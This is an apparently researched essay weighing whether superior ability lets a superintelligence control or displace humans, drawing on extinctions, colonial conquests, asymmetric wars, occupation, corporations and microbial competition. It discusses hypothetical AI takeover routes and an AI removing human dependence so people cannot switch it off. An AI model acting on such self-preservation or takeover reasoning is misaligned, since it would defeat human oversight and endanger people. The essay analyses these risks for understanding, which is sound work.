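We can't eliminate bacteria, but we don't want to either, so their survival is weak evidence about the limits of human power. Tuberculosis and cholera are fairer tests, because people have tried hard to get rid of both, without success.

Dependence of this kind could also protect people from an AI, as long as it needed them to run power stations and build chips. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) that an AI trying to preserve itself would have good reason to end that dependence, because people who can keep it running can also switch it off. We need soil bacteria because we can't build anything to do their work, but an AI with good enough robots could replace the people it relied on.

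### Why do big animals lose?

People now largely decide whether gorillas, whales and tigers survive, but not whether rats, mosquitoes and bacteria do. This difference is very old. Between about 50,000 and 3,000 years ago, around half of all land mammal species weighing over 40 kilograms died out, and Bar-On and colleagues attribute this partly to humans. The hunters had no guns or writing and did not know they were causing extinctions. Researchers still argue about how much the changing climate contributed.

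Breeding speed explains much of the pattern. Suppose a population would multiply by g each year if people left it alone, and people kill a share k of it each year. The population shrinks if g × (1 − k) is less than 1, or equivalently if k is greater than 1 − 1/g.

| Yearly growth if left alone | Share people must kill each year |
|---|---|
| 1.04 times (humans at their fastest) | 3.8% |
| 1.07 times (elephants at their fastest) | 6.5% |
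| 2 times | 50% |
| 10 times | 90% |
| 1,000 times | 99.9% |

A few hunters with spears could kill one elephant in 15 each year without noticing that the herds were shrinking, but killing 99.9% of the flies in a country every year would take a large permanent workforce. Species that breed slowly also take much longer to recover. If people killed 99% of a population and then stopped, elephants would need at least 68 years to restore their numbers, while bacteria that double every 20 minutes would need a little over two hours.

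Species that breed quickly also evolve faster, because each generation gives useful mutations another chance to spread. Elephants do evolve under hunting, but more slowly than bacteria. During Mozambique's civil war, poachers killed over 90% of the elephants in Gorongosa National Park for their ivory, and the share of females born without tusks rose from under a fifth to about half, a change comparable to one that bacteria can make in a day.

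A long record of surviving natural disasters gives a species little protection from humans who have a use for it. Klotz argues that general intelligence may be overrated as a survival strategy, because species without it have lasted far longer. Horseshoe crabs have existed for over 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as humans, and sharks have survived at least four of the five great mass extinctions. This is a fair point about how long intelligent species last. But fishing has cut the number of sharks and rays in the open ocean by about 70% since 1970, and drug companies catch horseshoe crabs every year and drain some of their blood to test vaccines.

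Size alone doesn't determine whether humans can control a species. The smallpox virus was tiny and spread quickly, but people were able to eradicate it because it had no host other than humans. Americans spent much of the 19th and 20th centuries shooting, trapping and poisoning wolves and coyotes. They nearly eliminated wolves from the United States outside Alaska, but coyotes, which are smaller, eat a wider range of food and replace their losses faster, spread into states where they had never lived.

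Large numbers don't guarantee a species' safety either. In the early 19th century North America had perhaps three to five billion passenger pigeons, which may have made them the most common birds in the world. They laid one egg at a time and nested in huge colonies that were easy to find. Hunters located the colonies by telegraph and reached them by railway, and the last bird died in a zoo in 1914.

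### Where would people come on this scale?

People who doubt that a superintelligence could defeat us sometimes point to bacteria. We are far more intelligent than bacteria and still can't get rid of them, so perhaps a superintelligence couldn't get rid of us.

Humans have few of the traits that protect bacteria, and on most of them are much closer to gorillas. An average person weighs about 50 kilograms, counting children. People usually have one baby at a time and take almost 20 years to raise it. They live in cities that are visible from space, and most carry phones that reveal where they are. There are eight billion humans, but there were also billions of passenger pigeons before humans drove them to extinction.

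People do have some advantages over gorillas. They live almost everywhere and can eat almost anything. If a catastrophe killed 99% of them, about 80 million would remain, far more than the number of gorillas and roughly the world's population 3,000 years ago. They can also recognise a threat and change their behaviour within days, without waiting for a mutation. Coyotes became wary of traps, but people can work out who is setting them and why.

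This last advantage is the one a superintelligence would be most likely to cancel. Bacteria survive our drugs because they evolve faster than we can invent new ones. Against an AI that thought thousands of times as fast as we do, we would be the slower side, as elephants were against us.

Human control over other species has also grown over time, although the human brain has hardly changed in 300,000 years. Early hunters could kill mammoths but could do nothing about smallpox. Later generations learned to prevent smallpox and then to eradicate it, and the next may be able to do the same to malaria mosquitoes. Each advance depended on new knowledge. This suggests that humans can't control some species in 2026 because we don't yet know how, and a superintelligence might be able to control many of them.

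Surviving as bacteria do would not be much of a victory. Humans may be unable to drive bacteria as a group to extinction, but we can kill them by boiling water, and a sick person who takes an antibiotic kills billions of them. The survival of other bacteria elsewhere does nothing to protect the ones being killed. If humans survived a hostile superintelligence only in the places where it didn't look, as rats have survived us, they would have lost nearly everything except their existence.

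The comparison with microbes works better against the claim that a superintelligence would control *everything*, including the bacteria in rocks, the viruses in the sea and the mosquitoes in puddles. Humans are far more intelligent than all of these but control only a small fraction of them. A superintelligence might control far more of them, or it might decide, as humans mostly have, that they aren't worth controlling.

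### Does it matter that most species leave each other alone?

The argument that powerful agents often settle into arrangements other than conquest rests on examples of three peaceful arrangements in nature: mutualism, avoidance and indifference. In mutualism, both sides gain. Gelada monkeys in Ethiopia let wolves wander among their young. The wolves leave the young monkeys alone and catch rodents more easily, and they may keep other predators away. In avoidance, each side keeps its distance because that is easier, as swimmers and jellyfish do. In indifference, the stronger side ignores the weaker one, as most people ignore plankton.

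These arrangements are far more common than extermination, so by this argument they are also the most likely outcome between humans and a misaligned AI. Greater ability needn't change the odds, because it makes cooperation and avoidance easier as well as killing. For example, people who had a weapon that could kill whole schools of jellyfish might still prefer a gadget that kept jellyfish away from swimmers.

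The low extinction rate across all species hides much heavier losses among animals that people had reason to kill. Biologists have recorded about 900 extinctions since 1500, out of some two million named species, or about one in 2,000. Many more must have gone unrecorded, but even if the true number were ten times as high, people would have spared more than 99% of species. Almost all of those species are insects, plants, worms and the like, most of which have nothing that people want. Among land mammals over 40 kilograms, which people could hunt for food and which sometimes preyed on them, about half died out.

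In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio and colleagues think that invasive species are a better analogy for AI than predators are. Predators and prey occupy different niches, and a predator that wiped out its prey would starve. AI developers, by contrast, are explicitly trying to build systems that do what humans do. When a newcomer lives the same way as a native species and does it better, the native species tends to have a smaller role afterward, if it survives.

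Our ancestors' closest rivals were other kinds of human. Around 100,000 years ago they shared the world with at least four, including the Neanderthals in Europe and western Asia. All are now extinct, though many people still carry a little of their DNA. Nobody knows how much our ancestors contributed to their extinction, and four cases are too few to support a firm conclusion. But these cases are more relevant to a contest between two intelligent species than any number of examples involving animals like jellyfish.

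Whales are a good test of whether greater ability leaves the odds unchanged. Until the 1860s, whalers mostly left blue whales alone because they were too fast for sailing ships and rowing boats and usually sank when they died. In 1850 this could have seemed a stable case of avoidance. Then whalers got steam engines and exploding harpoons, and within about a century they had killed more than 99% of the blue whales around Antarctica. People were also learning to make substitutes for whale oil, so their growing ability did make it easier to leave whales alone, as the argument implies, but the substitutes didn't replace whale oil in time to prevent this. Countries agreed to stop commercial whaling only in the 1980s, when there were few whales left to catch.

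*The global biomass of mammals since 1850* estimates that the total weight of marine mammals has fallen by about 70% since the 1850s, while only about 2% of their species have died out. Counting only the surviving species would therefore give the false impression that humans and marine mammals had coexisted peacefully.

Indifference can be as dangerous as hostility. People who clear rainforest to plant soya kill frogs, usually without any hostility towards them. Under the hopeful argument, an indifferent AI could still destroy us by accident, depending on its goals. An AI whose only goal was to master Go might hardly affect us, whereas one whose goal was to turn the Earth into a perfect sphere would kill everyone.

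So it matters how far an AI's needs would overlap with ours. In some ways they would overlap less than two animals' needs do. An AI doesn't eat, and it could put its machines in deserts where few people want to live. It would need energy, but the sunlight that reaches the Earth's surface carries roughly 5,000 times as much energy as humanity uses, which is plenty for both until growth uses it up. If AI systems used as much energy as humanity does today and doubled their use every two years, they would need all of that sunlight, including the part that grows our food, in about 25 years.

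## Does superior ability give control over other people?

People, armies and governments also differ in ability. If superior ability generally brought control, the cleverest people and the strongest countries should have far more control than everyone else.

### Do the cleverest people end up in charge?

Grace doubts that clever people rule the rest of us. She cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130, higher than that of about 98% of the population, earn roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. Over a 40-year career that adds up to $240,000 to $740,000, which could buy a nicer house but not much political influence. Elected politicians are only slightly cleverer than average, and Mensa, a society for people with very high IQs, doesn't have major influence in the world.

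The economists Renée Adams, Matti Keloharju and Samuli Knüpfer compared Swedish men's scores on military intelligence tests with the jobs they later held. The median chief executive of a large company had scored in the top 17%. That is well above average, but about one man in six scored at least as well, and hardly any of them run large companies.

Perhaps clever people often want something other than power. In 1952 Israel offered Albert Einstein its presidency, a largely ceremonial job, and he turned it down. If this is a big part of why more clever people don't hold power, their careers are weaker evidence about an AI that did want it.

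Grace again attributes most of people's power to shared knowledge and cooperation. A woman twice as clever as everyone else gets a larger share of the technology that everyone else can buy, rather than technology that is twice as good. The size of her share depends on whether other people employ her, listen to her or elect her president. An AI would depend on society in the same way, and people might refuse to let it own property, vote or hold office.

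Grace allows an exception for achievements that depend on the few best people in a field. If the best mathematicians can solve problems of difficulty nine but not ten, humanity can't solve a ten either. An AI only slightly better than the best mathematician could therefore surpass everyone at once. AI systems can now solve important open problems in mathematics, according to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). A small lead over the best individual could matter a great deal in such work, but much less in building a dam.

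Grace uses chess to argue that humans differ enough in ability for comparisons between them to be informative about an AI far above them all. About 2,000 rating points separate the best human players from the worst. Amateurs are between 400 and 2,800 points better than someone who moves at random, according to rough guesses from a chess forum. Computers reached amateur level in the 1950s but didn't beat the world champion until 1997.

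So the human range is wide, at least in chess. But chess programs have passed the top of it, and no grandmaster now has a realistic chance against a good one. We can't use figures on IQ and earnings to predict what would happen to someone that far ahead of everyone else in every kind of thinking, because no such person has ever lived. But even the best chess program in the world has no power over a grandmaster, who can close his laptop and stop playing.

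### How did a few hundred soldiers topple empires?

In 2020 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led a well-known forecast of rapid progress to superintelligence, argued that the conquests of Hernán Cortés, Francisco Pizarro and Afonso de Albuquerque in the early 16th century were precedents for an AI takeover. Each man began with a tiny share of the world's resources and knew little about the places he attacked. Their technology was better than their opponents', but Kokotajlo thought the gap was modest, since this was long before the industrial revolution. He argued that their success makes it less far-fetched that a small AI project could take over the world.

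Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers. He took the Aztec emperor, Moctezuma, hostage in his own capital, but in 1520 the Aztecs drove the Spaniards out and killed hundreds of them. Smallpox then spread through the city and killed Moctezuma's successor. Cortés returned and besieged the city in 1521 with about 900 Spaniards and tens of thousands of local allies, many from Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs.

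Pizarro had only 168 men when he captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532. An epidemic, probably smallpox, seems to have killed the previous emperor a few years earlier, and Atahualpa had just defeated his brother in a war of succession. The people of the empire were used to obeying one man, so whoever held him could give orders to millions. Pizarro had also learned from Cortés that taking a ruler hostage could work.

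Albuquerque's victories are harder to explain by disease, because people around the Indian Ocean had lived with the same infections as Europeans for centuries. He used good ships and cannon to capture Goa in 1510, Malacca in 1511 and Hormuz in 1515. Local rivalries also helped him, as did the backing of a small kingdom.

These men and their successors had only limited control afterwards. Albuquerque's successors held ports and made merchants buy passes to sail between them, but they ruled little of the land behind the ports. They also failed in one of Portugal's main aims, which was to stop Asian merchants from shipping pepper to Europe through the Red Sea. In Peru, an independent Inca state survived in the mountains until 1572, 40 years after Atahualpa's capture. The conquerors also fought one another. Pizarro was murdered in 1541 by supporters of his former partner, and five years later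 his brother's army killed the viceroy whom the king had sent to govern the conquerors.

This was still a catastrophe for the conquered, even though the invaders quarrelled among themselves and had incomplete control. By 1600 the native population of Mexico had fallen by well over half, mostly because of disease, and the survivors had lost their say over who governed them.

The cases also include only conquests that succeeded. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida with about 300 men, and only four of them reached Mexico. The Mapuche of southern Chile had no emperor to capture, and they kept Spain out of most of their land for more than two centuries. A society that gives all its orders through one office is easier to take over than one with many independent leaders. In this respect, a modern country's electricity grid and payment systems may be more like Atahualpa's empire than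 like the Mapuche.

None of this is evidence that the conquerors were more intelligent than the people they defeated. They had steel, horses, ships and experience, and some were very good at exploiting other people's quarrels. An AI could be good at that too. Cortés relied on interpreters, above all an enslaved woman called Malintzin, to find the Aztecs' enemies, whereas a language model could talk to every faction in the world at once. But it would need factions willing to ally with it, and its allies might want to keep some power for themselves.

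### Do stronger countries get their way?

The stronger side wins most wars between unequal opponents, but it fails to win a surprising number of them. In *How the Weak Win Wars* (2001), the political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft examined nearly 200 such wars from 1800 to 1998. He measured each side's strength by multiplying the size of its armed forces by its population. He then halved the stronger side's figure, because strong countries usually have other commitments, and included the war if the result was still at least five times the weaker side's. A country could therefore count as the strong side if its armed forces and population were each just over three times as large as its opponent's.

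The strong side won about 71% of these wars, but its advantage shrank over time:

| Period | Wars won by the weak side |
|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 12% |
| 1850–1899 | 21% |
| 1900–1949 | 35% |
| 1950–1998 | 55% |

Arreguín-Toft explains this by strategy. A direct strategy aims to destroy the enemy's army, and an indirect one the enemy's will to fight, for example through guerrilla warfare or attacks on civilians. The strong side won 76% of the time when both sides used the same kind of strategy, but the weak side won 63% of the time when one was direct and the other indirect. In Vietnam the United States could win almost any large battle, but its opponents avoided most large battles and waited for Americans to tire of the war.

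These defeats offer only limited reassurance about a superintelligence. The strong sides often lost because they chose the wrong strategy or because the war mattered less to them than to their opponents. A superintelligence would presumably choose its strategies well, and it might have no voters who wanted to end the war. The weak sides that won were also mostly fighting people who thought about as fast as they did, and many had help from another powerful country.

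The American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 created an even larger gap. During those four years, communists seized power in Czechoslovakia, Soviet forces blockaded West Berlin, and Mao Zedong's army won most of the Chinese civil war. The United States prevented none of this, nor did it stop the Soviet Union from testing its own bomb in August 1949.

One reason is that they had few bombs, only about a dozen in mid-1947. But more bombs wouldn't have solved the whole problem. In May 1949 an American military committee led by Hubert Harmon assessed a plan to attack 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack would kill 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30% to 40%, but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or seriously weaken its leaders' hold on the population.

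The American government also never tried to rule the world, so we can't tell how far it would have got. But its nuclear monopoly shows that a government can have a terrible weapon to itself and still fail to get its way on matters it cares about. A threat to destroy a city is useful only if people believe it, and few believed that the Americans would destroy Moscow over the government of Czechoslovakia. An AI with no qualms about mass killing might make more believable threats. It might also have more precise weapons, which would give it options between destroying a city and doing nothing.

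### Why does ruling cost more than winning?

In 2003 American-led forces took Baghdad in three weeks, then spent years failing to bring order to Iraq. James Quinlivan, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, had found that the hard cases among earlier attempts to pacify hostile populations took about 20 soldiers or police for every 1,000 inhabitants. Iraq, with 25 million people, would have needed 500,000 at that ratio, several times as many as the invaders had. A world of eight billion would need 160 million.

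Ruling people takes more than conquering them, because a ruler has to keep things working the way he wants rather than just break them. He needs to know what people are doing, which they have reasons to hide. A farmer who expects a tax on grain, for example, may bury some of it. The ruler also needs officials and soldiers to carry out his orders, and they have plans of their own. Spanish officials in the Americas had a formula for royal commands they didn't intend to carry out: "I obey but do not comply." Ordinary people also have to go along with his orders most of the time, because no ruler can put a guard beside every worker.

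A ruler's control weakens with each level of officials between him and the people he rules. Suppose each official supervises ten others and each level carries out 90% of what the level above wants. A ruler needs six levels to reach a million people, so about 53% (0.9⁶) of what he wants gets done at the bottom. With nine levels, enough for a billion people, this falls to 39%. If each level carried out 99% instead, the ruler of a billion people would get 91% of what he wants.

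Rulers usually make governing easier by sharing power. Around 1900, roughly a thousand senior British officials governed nearly 300 million people in India. This was possible only because Indian clerks, policemen, soldiers and princes did most of the governing, and the princes kept considerable power in return.

A superintelligence that could copy itself would avoid some of these problems. It could put a copy in every post instead of hiring officials, and the copies wouldn't take bribes or defect as long as they still shared its aims. It could read and compare billions of messages, which no secret police force could do with human staff. It would still know little about things that people never recorded, and it would need robots or human helpers to search a barn.

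Getting people to comply is a harder problem for an AI to solve by copying itself. A million copies can give a million times as many orders, but the people who receive them can still work slowly, lie or refuse. The AI would have to pay, frighten or persuade those people, or manage without them.

The difficulty of ruling people protects them only from someone who needs something from them, so the worst outcome for people would be a superintelligence that could manage without them. The Spaniards in Mexico wanted labour and taxes, so they needed the survivors alive and often left local nobles in office. British settlers in Tasmania mostly wanted land for sheep. Within about 30 years of their arrival in 1803, nearly all Aboriginal Tasmanians were dead or in exile on a smaller island.

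### Is capability the same as power?

In the 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that debates about superintelligence confuse capability with power. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment, which is power to do things rather than power over other people. They think humans are powerful because of their tools, not their biology, and that AI is one more tool. On that view, an AI should be compared with a person who has good AI. They also expect people and organisations to stay mostly in control, with more and more of their work consisting of controlling AI, a point Wladawsky-Berger (2025) highlights.

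dkalish, in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, picks out a diagram in the essay as the heart of the disagreement. People who worry about superintelligence treat a more capable system as more powerful almost automatically, so they concentrate on keeping control of it. Narayanan and Kapoor put a step in between, where people decide what a system may do, and they look for safety in institutions, incentives and regulation. In a follow-up for their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they argue that many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. A brilliant AI doctor can't prescribe a drug if the law reserves that right for humans.

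Grace also argues that tools can narrow an AI's advantage over people. An AI working alone might have made pictures much faster than a human artist in 2015, but hardly any faster than an artist in late 2022 who had an image generator. She expects independent AI to keep an edge mainly in quick, small tasks. Someone good at mental arithmetic may save money on groceries because she does sums constantly, but a person buying a house has time to find a calculator. Wars and financial crises, however, can require people to make very large decisions quickly.

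The main published reply is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project. It argues that although nobody can say whether Mozart was cleverer than Einstein, he was certainly cleverer than a tree shrew, so the difficulties of defining intelligence don't matter when the gap is large enough. It also disputes that caution would hold AI back for long. Narayanan and Kapoor drew their evidence partly from hospitals and courts, which adopt new methods slowly. The AI Futures Project expects the most eager users to set the pace, and it is most concerned about AI developers, governments and armed forces. A superintelligence working for them could help remove the remaining obstacles, for example by influencing the officials who write the rules.

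*AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 critique, grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035. It argues that the more important question is whether AI could change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology has.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that power needs more than capability, as the history of conquest and occupation confirms. Whether external limits can contain an AI depends on the people who enforce them. If the AI could predict what those people would do and persuade them to give way, the limits would be much weaker than they look. Narayanan and Kapoor recognized this and made a prediction about each skill.

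### Can AI out-predict people?

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in an essay that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the humans worked in teams with simple automated tools. Chess rewards enormous amounts of calculation, but they argued that good forecasting teams are already close to as accurate as the randomness of events allows. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the essay, Narayanan writes that most tasks aren't like chess.

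AI forecasters have improved quickly since then. In early 2026 the forecasting site Metaculus compared ten professional forecasters with a team of leading AI systems on 99 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver. On a scale where zero is a tie, the AI team scored −1.25, too close to zero to show which group forecast better, whereas an AI team had scored −20 in the second quarter of 2025. Nine of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI.

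In July the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that there was no longer a statistically significant difference between the performance of several AI systems and that of superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the AI systems were being compared with human forecasts made two years earlier, in 2024. The institute acknowledges this limitation and planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn. In September AI systems came first, second and fifth in the Metaculus Cup, against hundreds of entrants. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best, and the questions covered only four months.

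So the prediction still holds as worded, because matching the best humans isn't meaningfully outperforming them. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* treats this as a good test. If AI levels off near the best humans, Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about other skills too, and if it keeps improving, we should worry that it will do the same elsewhere. Scott Alexander, the blog's author, expected to have a good idea of the answer within a year.

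*The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) gives some evidence for a limit. On ForecastBench questions that came with a price from a prediction market, where people bet on events, none of the 527 forecasters tested, human or AI, reliably beat the price. But a market price combines many people's knowledge, and some AI systems bet in these markets too, so the price may be much harder to beat than any human team.

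The claim that forecasting isn't like chess looks weaker. Telling the Future, written by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, says AI's main advantage is speed, since it can do a week of his research in half an hour. For one question, an AI read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. Narayanan and Kapoor might answer that human forecasters can use AI too. They can, but this answer makes the view harder to test, because a team that simply copied an AI's forecasts would always match it.

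To control events, an AI would also have to predict the effects of its own actions. This is a different skill from predicting what will happen anyway, since someone who can forecast a war accurately may not know how to prevent it. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems equal or beat top humans on standard forecasting questions, but that experts still think they are worse than the best superforecasters at conditional ones, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

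Good forecasting doesn't lead to unlimited wealth either. Astral Codex Ten describes an entrepreneur whose AI turned $35 into about $2 million in seven months on a prediction market. Repeating that return would have given him more than $100 billion, but he said he couldn't, because his AI had already taken most of the easy money and other people's AIs were now competing for the rest.

### Can AI talk people round?

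Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. The evidence against this prediction is stronger. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, describes four experiments with almost 19,000 conversations between persuaders and 6,923 people, about political issues and donations to charity. The human persuaders included professional canvassers and world champion debaters, who could choose their issues, research them in advance and win bonuses of £1,000. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, and humans could match them only when the researchers artificially constrained the AI.

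Getting someone to harm herself is different from changing her mind about a policy, and an earlier experiment by Schoenegger, Salvi and many colleagues comes closer to testing it. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, people took a quiz for money while a persuader tried to steer them to particular answers, some right and some wrong. AI persuaders succeeded more often than humans who were paid for success, and people steered to wrong answers by the AI earned less.

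The quiz takers didn't know they were acting against their interests, and they had only a little money at stake. A guard containing an AI would know it might be lying. A revised version of the study, *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), also found that AI's advantage depended on the model and on whether it was telling the truth, and that this advantage shrank as people dealt with the AI repeatedly. That decline matters for ruling because a ruler has to keep the same people obedient for years. The models in that study are now old, though, and newer ones may keep their advantage for longer.

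*AI is not normal technology* says that Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions about persuasion and forecasting are both already false or soon will be. That is fair for persuasion, at least in written conversations, but premature for forecasting. Better persuasion would make ruling easier, because willing subjects need fewer guards. It would help an AI most where people heard from nobody else, but in an election or a trial, both sides could have an excellent AI. Grace imagines incredible virtual prosecutors facing incredible virtual defence lawyers, and the courts carrying on much as before.

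### If corporations haven't taken over, why would AI?

Large companies can do things that no individual could, such as designing an airliner. They use money and influence to pursue goals, above all profit, that differ from what most people want. Grace replaces "AI" with "corporation" throughout the argument for AI catastrophe and finds that most of it still fits. Yet few people expect corporations to end humanity, even if they complain about them. She concludes that the argument either proves too much, because it would also predict catastrophe from corporations, or lacks an explanation of what makes AI different.

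Governments have restrained some very powerful companies. Around 1880 Standard Oil controlled about 90% of American oil refining, and in 1911 the Supreme Court broke it into 34 companies. Standard Oil had plenty of money and excellent lawyers, but the government could enforce its decisions through the courts and the police.

The East India Company is a more worrying example. It began in 1600 as a group of London merchants, and by the early 19th century it ruled much of India with an army about twice the size of Britain's. Parliament gradually tightened its control over the company and took over its territory in 1858, after a huge rebellion that began among the company's Indian soldiers. But for most of the previous century, the people the company ruled had little power to restrain it. It kept collecting taxes in Bengal during the famine of 1770, which probably killed millions.

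Formal control over a company can also be weaker than it looks. In November 2023 OpenAI's board used its legal power to dismiss Sam Altman. More than 90% of the staff threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire them. Within five days Altman was back, and most of the directors who had dismissed him were gone.

Grace considers three possible differences between corporations and AI. Corporations are made of humans, who can restrain them from within, and they may be less intelligent or less single-minded than a superintelligence. All three seem important. The people in a company of 100,000 still think at human speed, and its departments often work against one another. Employees can leak documents, go on strike or refuse to break the law, and the staff who saved Altman's job could have used the same power against him.

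Corporations are therefore good evidence that a powerful agent with the wrong goals can live under laws it would rather not have, but weaker evidence about an agent that doesn't depend on human employees. Narayanan recommends worrying about unchecked capitalism instead of superintelligence, partly because many proposed defences against superintelligence would concentrate power in governments and large companies. But the two worries overlap. If AI systems did nearly all of a company's work, its managers would still face courts and competitors, but they would have hardly any employees who could refuse an order or call a journalist.

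## Does the strongest microbe take over its ecosystem?

Courts, competitors and employees can restrain a powerful company. Microbes have no courts, so they offer a simpler test of whether the best competitor ends up with everything. Sometimes it does. In the 1930s the Russian biologist Georgy Gause grew similar species of yeast together on the same food, and did the same with paramecia, single-celled pond creatures. *A new proof of the competitive exclusion principle in the chemostat* (Rapaport and Veruete, 2017) recounts that the more competitive species systematically eliminated the other.

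Ecologists call this competitive exclusion. If it happened everywhere, it would support people who expect one superintelligence to displace everyone else.

### Winning by eating

The standard setting for competitive exclusion is a chemostat, a stirred vessel of microbes. A pump adds fresh broth at a steady rate, and old broth flows out at the same rate, carrying microbes with it. The dilution rate, D, is the flow per hour as a fraction of the vessel's volume. A strain has to grow at rate D just to replace the cells it loses.

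How fast it grows depends on R, the level of the scarcest nutrient in the broth. A common formula for the growth rate is mR/(K + R). Here m is the strain's maximum growth rate, and K, the half-saturation constant, is the nutrient level at which it grows half as fast as that. Setting the growth rate equal to D and solving for R gives the lowest nutrient level on which the strain can hold its numbers, which ecologists call R* ("R-star"):

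R* = DK/(m − D)

Whenever the nutrient is above a strain's R*, the strain multiplies and eats more, which lowers the nutrient level. The strain with the lowest R* keeps growing until the nutrient falls to its own R*. At that level every other strain loses cells faster than it can replace them, so it starves without being attacked.

Suppose that strain A has m = 1.0 and K = 2, and strain B has m = 0.8 and K = 1:

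| Dilution rate (D) | R* of strain A | R* of strain B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.67 | B |
| 0.6 | 3.00 | 3.00 | Neither |
| 0.7 | 4.67 | 7.00 | A |

So neither strain is stronger in all conditions. B copes better when food is scarce, and A grows faster when there is plenty. Slow pumping gives the microbes time to eat the food down to a level that only B can live on. Fast pumping favors A because the microbes must grow quickly to avoid being washed out.

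Even a small advantage lets B eliminate A, but more slowly. At D = 0.5, A's numbers halve about every 15 hours once B has brought the nutrient down to 1.67, so a billion cells of A would be gone in less than three weeks. At D = 0.59, B's R* is only about 2% lower than A's. A still disappears, but its numbers take five days to halve.

Rapaport and Veruete prove the rule for any number of strains, provided that each grows faster with more food and that all wash out at the same rate. The eventual winner can start with a tiny share of the population, and another strain can lead for a while first. *Ecology and evolution of competitive trait variation in natural phytoplankton communities* cites a review in which about 75% of experimental tests supported the theory.

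The reversal in the table can happen with real bacteria too. In *Effect of the dilution rate on microbial competition*, Winkler, Boets and colleagues (2017) studied two kinds that feed on nitrite in sewage works. *Nitrospira* grows slowly but needs little nitrite, while *Nitrobacter* grows faster but needs more. In their simulations, *Nitrospira* won at low dilution rates, but *Nitrobacter* won once the rate passed about 0.64 a day. *Nitrospira* could have survived alone at rates up to 0.67, so between those two rates it lost only because it had a competitor.

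The winner in a chemostat takes all the food, but it doesn't control the vessel. If someone turns the pump up from 0.5 to 0.7, A displaces B, provided that a few cells of A are left. At 0.9, B would wash out even without competitors. Bacteria can't discover that there is a pump, but a superintelligence that had displaced its rivals would look for whatever it depended on and try to secure it.

### Why is the sea not full of one species?

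Hutchinson (1961), in *The Paradox of the Plankton*, pointed out that lakes and oceans seem to break the rule. Plant-like plankton, which drift in the water, live on light and much the same dissolved nutrients. In summer those nutrients run very short, so competition should be severe. Yet many species live together in a small volume of well-stirred water, where, according to the theory, one should have displaced the rest.

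The theory follows mathematically from its assumptions, so at least one of them must be false in a lake, and Hutchinson used the theory to work out which. He mainly suspected the assumption that conditions stay the same long enough for one species to win. Bacteria that breed very fast may finish competing before the season changes, but plankton that breed over days or weeks may not. By the time one species is close to winning, the water has warmed or a nutrient has run out, and another species has the advantage.

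By the same reasoning, a changing world would protect people better from a slow competitor than from a fast one. If an AI needed 50 years to displace people, new laws, inventions and alliances might repeatedly change who was ahead, but most of those changes would come too late if the AI needed only six months.

Hutchinson recognised that changing conditions can't be the whole explanation for the plankton. If the advantage keeps passing from one species to another, some species should die out by chance during a bad spell. But mud from the bottom of one lake shows that several species of algae lived there together for centuries or longer. He therefore considered other explanations. An efficient species may depend on vitamins that a less efficient rival releases, and predators can hold back a species that would otherwise win. But he doubted that these two effects could keep dozens of species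 together.

Later researchers found other possible explanations. In some models, competition between several species makes their numbers rise and fall forever, even in constant conditions, so no species ever takes over completely. The open ocean is also less uniform than it looks, because currents and eddies divide it into patches.

Two species may also differ in some way that nobody has thought to measure. *Stable coexistence of equivalent nutrient competitors through niche differentiation* describes an experiment with two kinds of plankton that had almost the same R* for phosphorus. In theory their shares should have drifted at random, but the mixture settled at the same proportions whatever the starting ones, because the two kinds used different parts of the light spectrum.

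Many of these explanations assume that no species is best at everything. *Nutrient levels and trade-offs control diversity in a serial dilution ecosystem* makes this assumption precise. If each species must split a limited capacity among several nutrients, any number of species can coexist on a suitable mixture. But if one species needed less of every nutrient than its rivals, adding more kinds of nutrient wouldn't help the rivals survive. A superintelligence would have nearly that advantage in cognitive work. It would still face trade-offs, because a chip that is designing drugs can't run a bank at the same time.

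### Rock, paper, scissors in a dish

Coexistence can also depend on which microbes come into contact. In 2002 Benjamin Kerr, Brendan Bohannan and two colleagues tested this with three strains of *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium. As Stanford University's *'Rock-paper-scissors' preserves biodiversity in bacterial neighborhoods* explains, one strain makes a poison it is immune to, a second is sensitive to the poison, and a third is resistant. The mutation that keeps the poison out also lets in less food, so the resistant strain grows more slowly than the sensitive one. The poison-making strain grows slowest of all because it carries the genes for the poison. So the poison-making strain kills the sensitive strain, the sensitive strain outgrows the resistant one, and the resistant strain outgrows the poison-making one.

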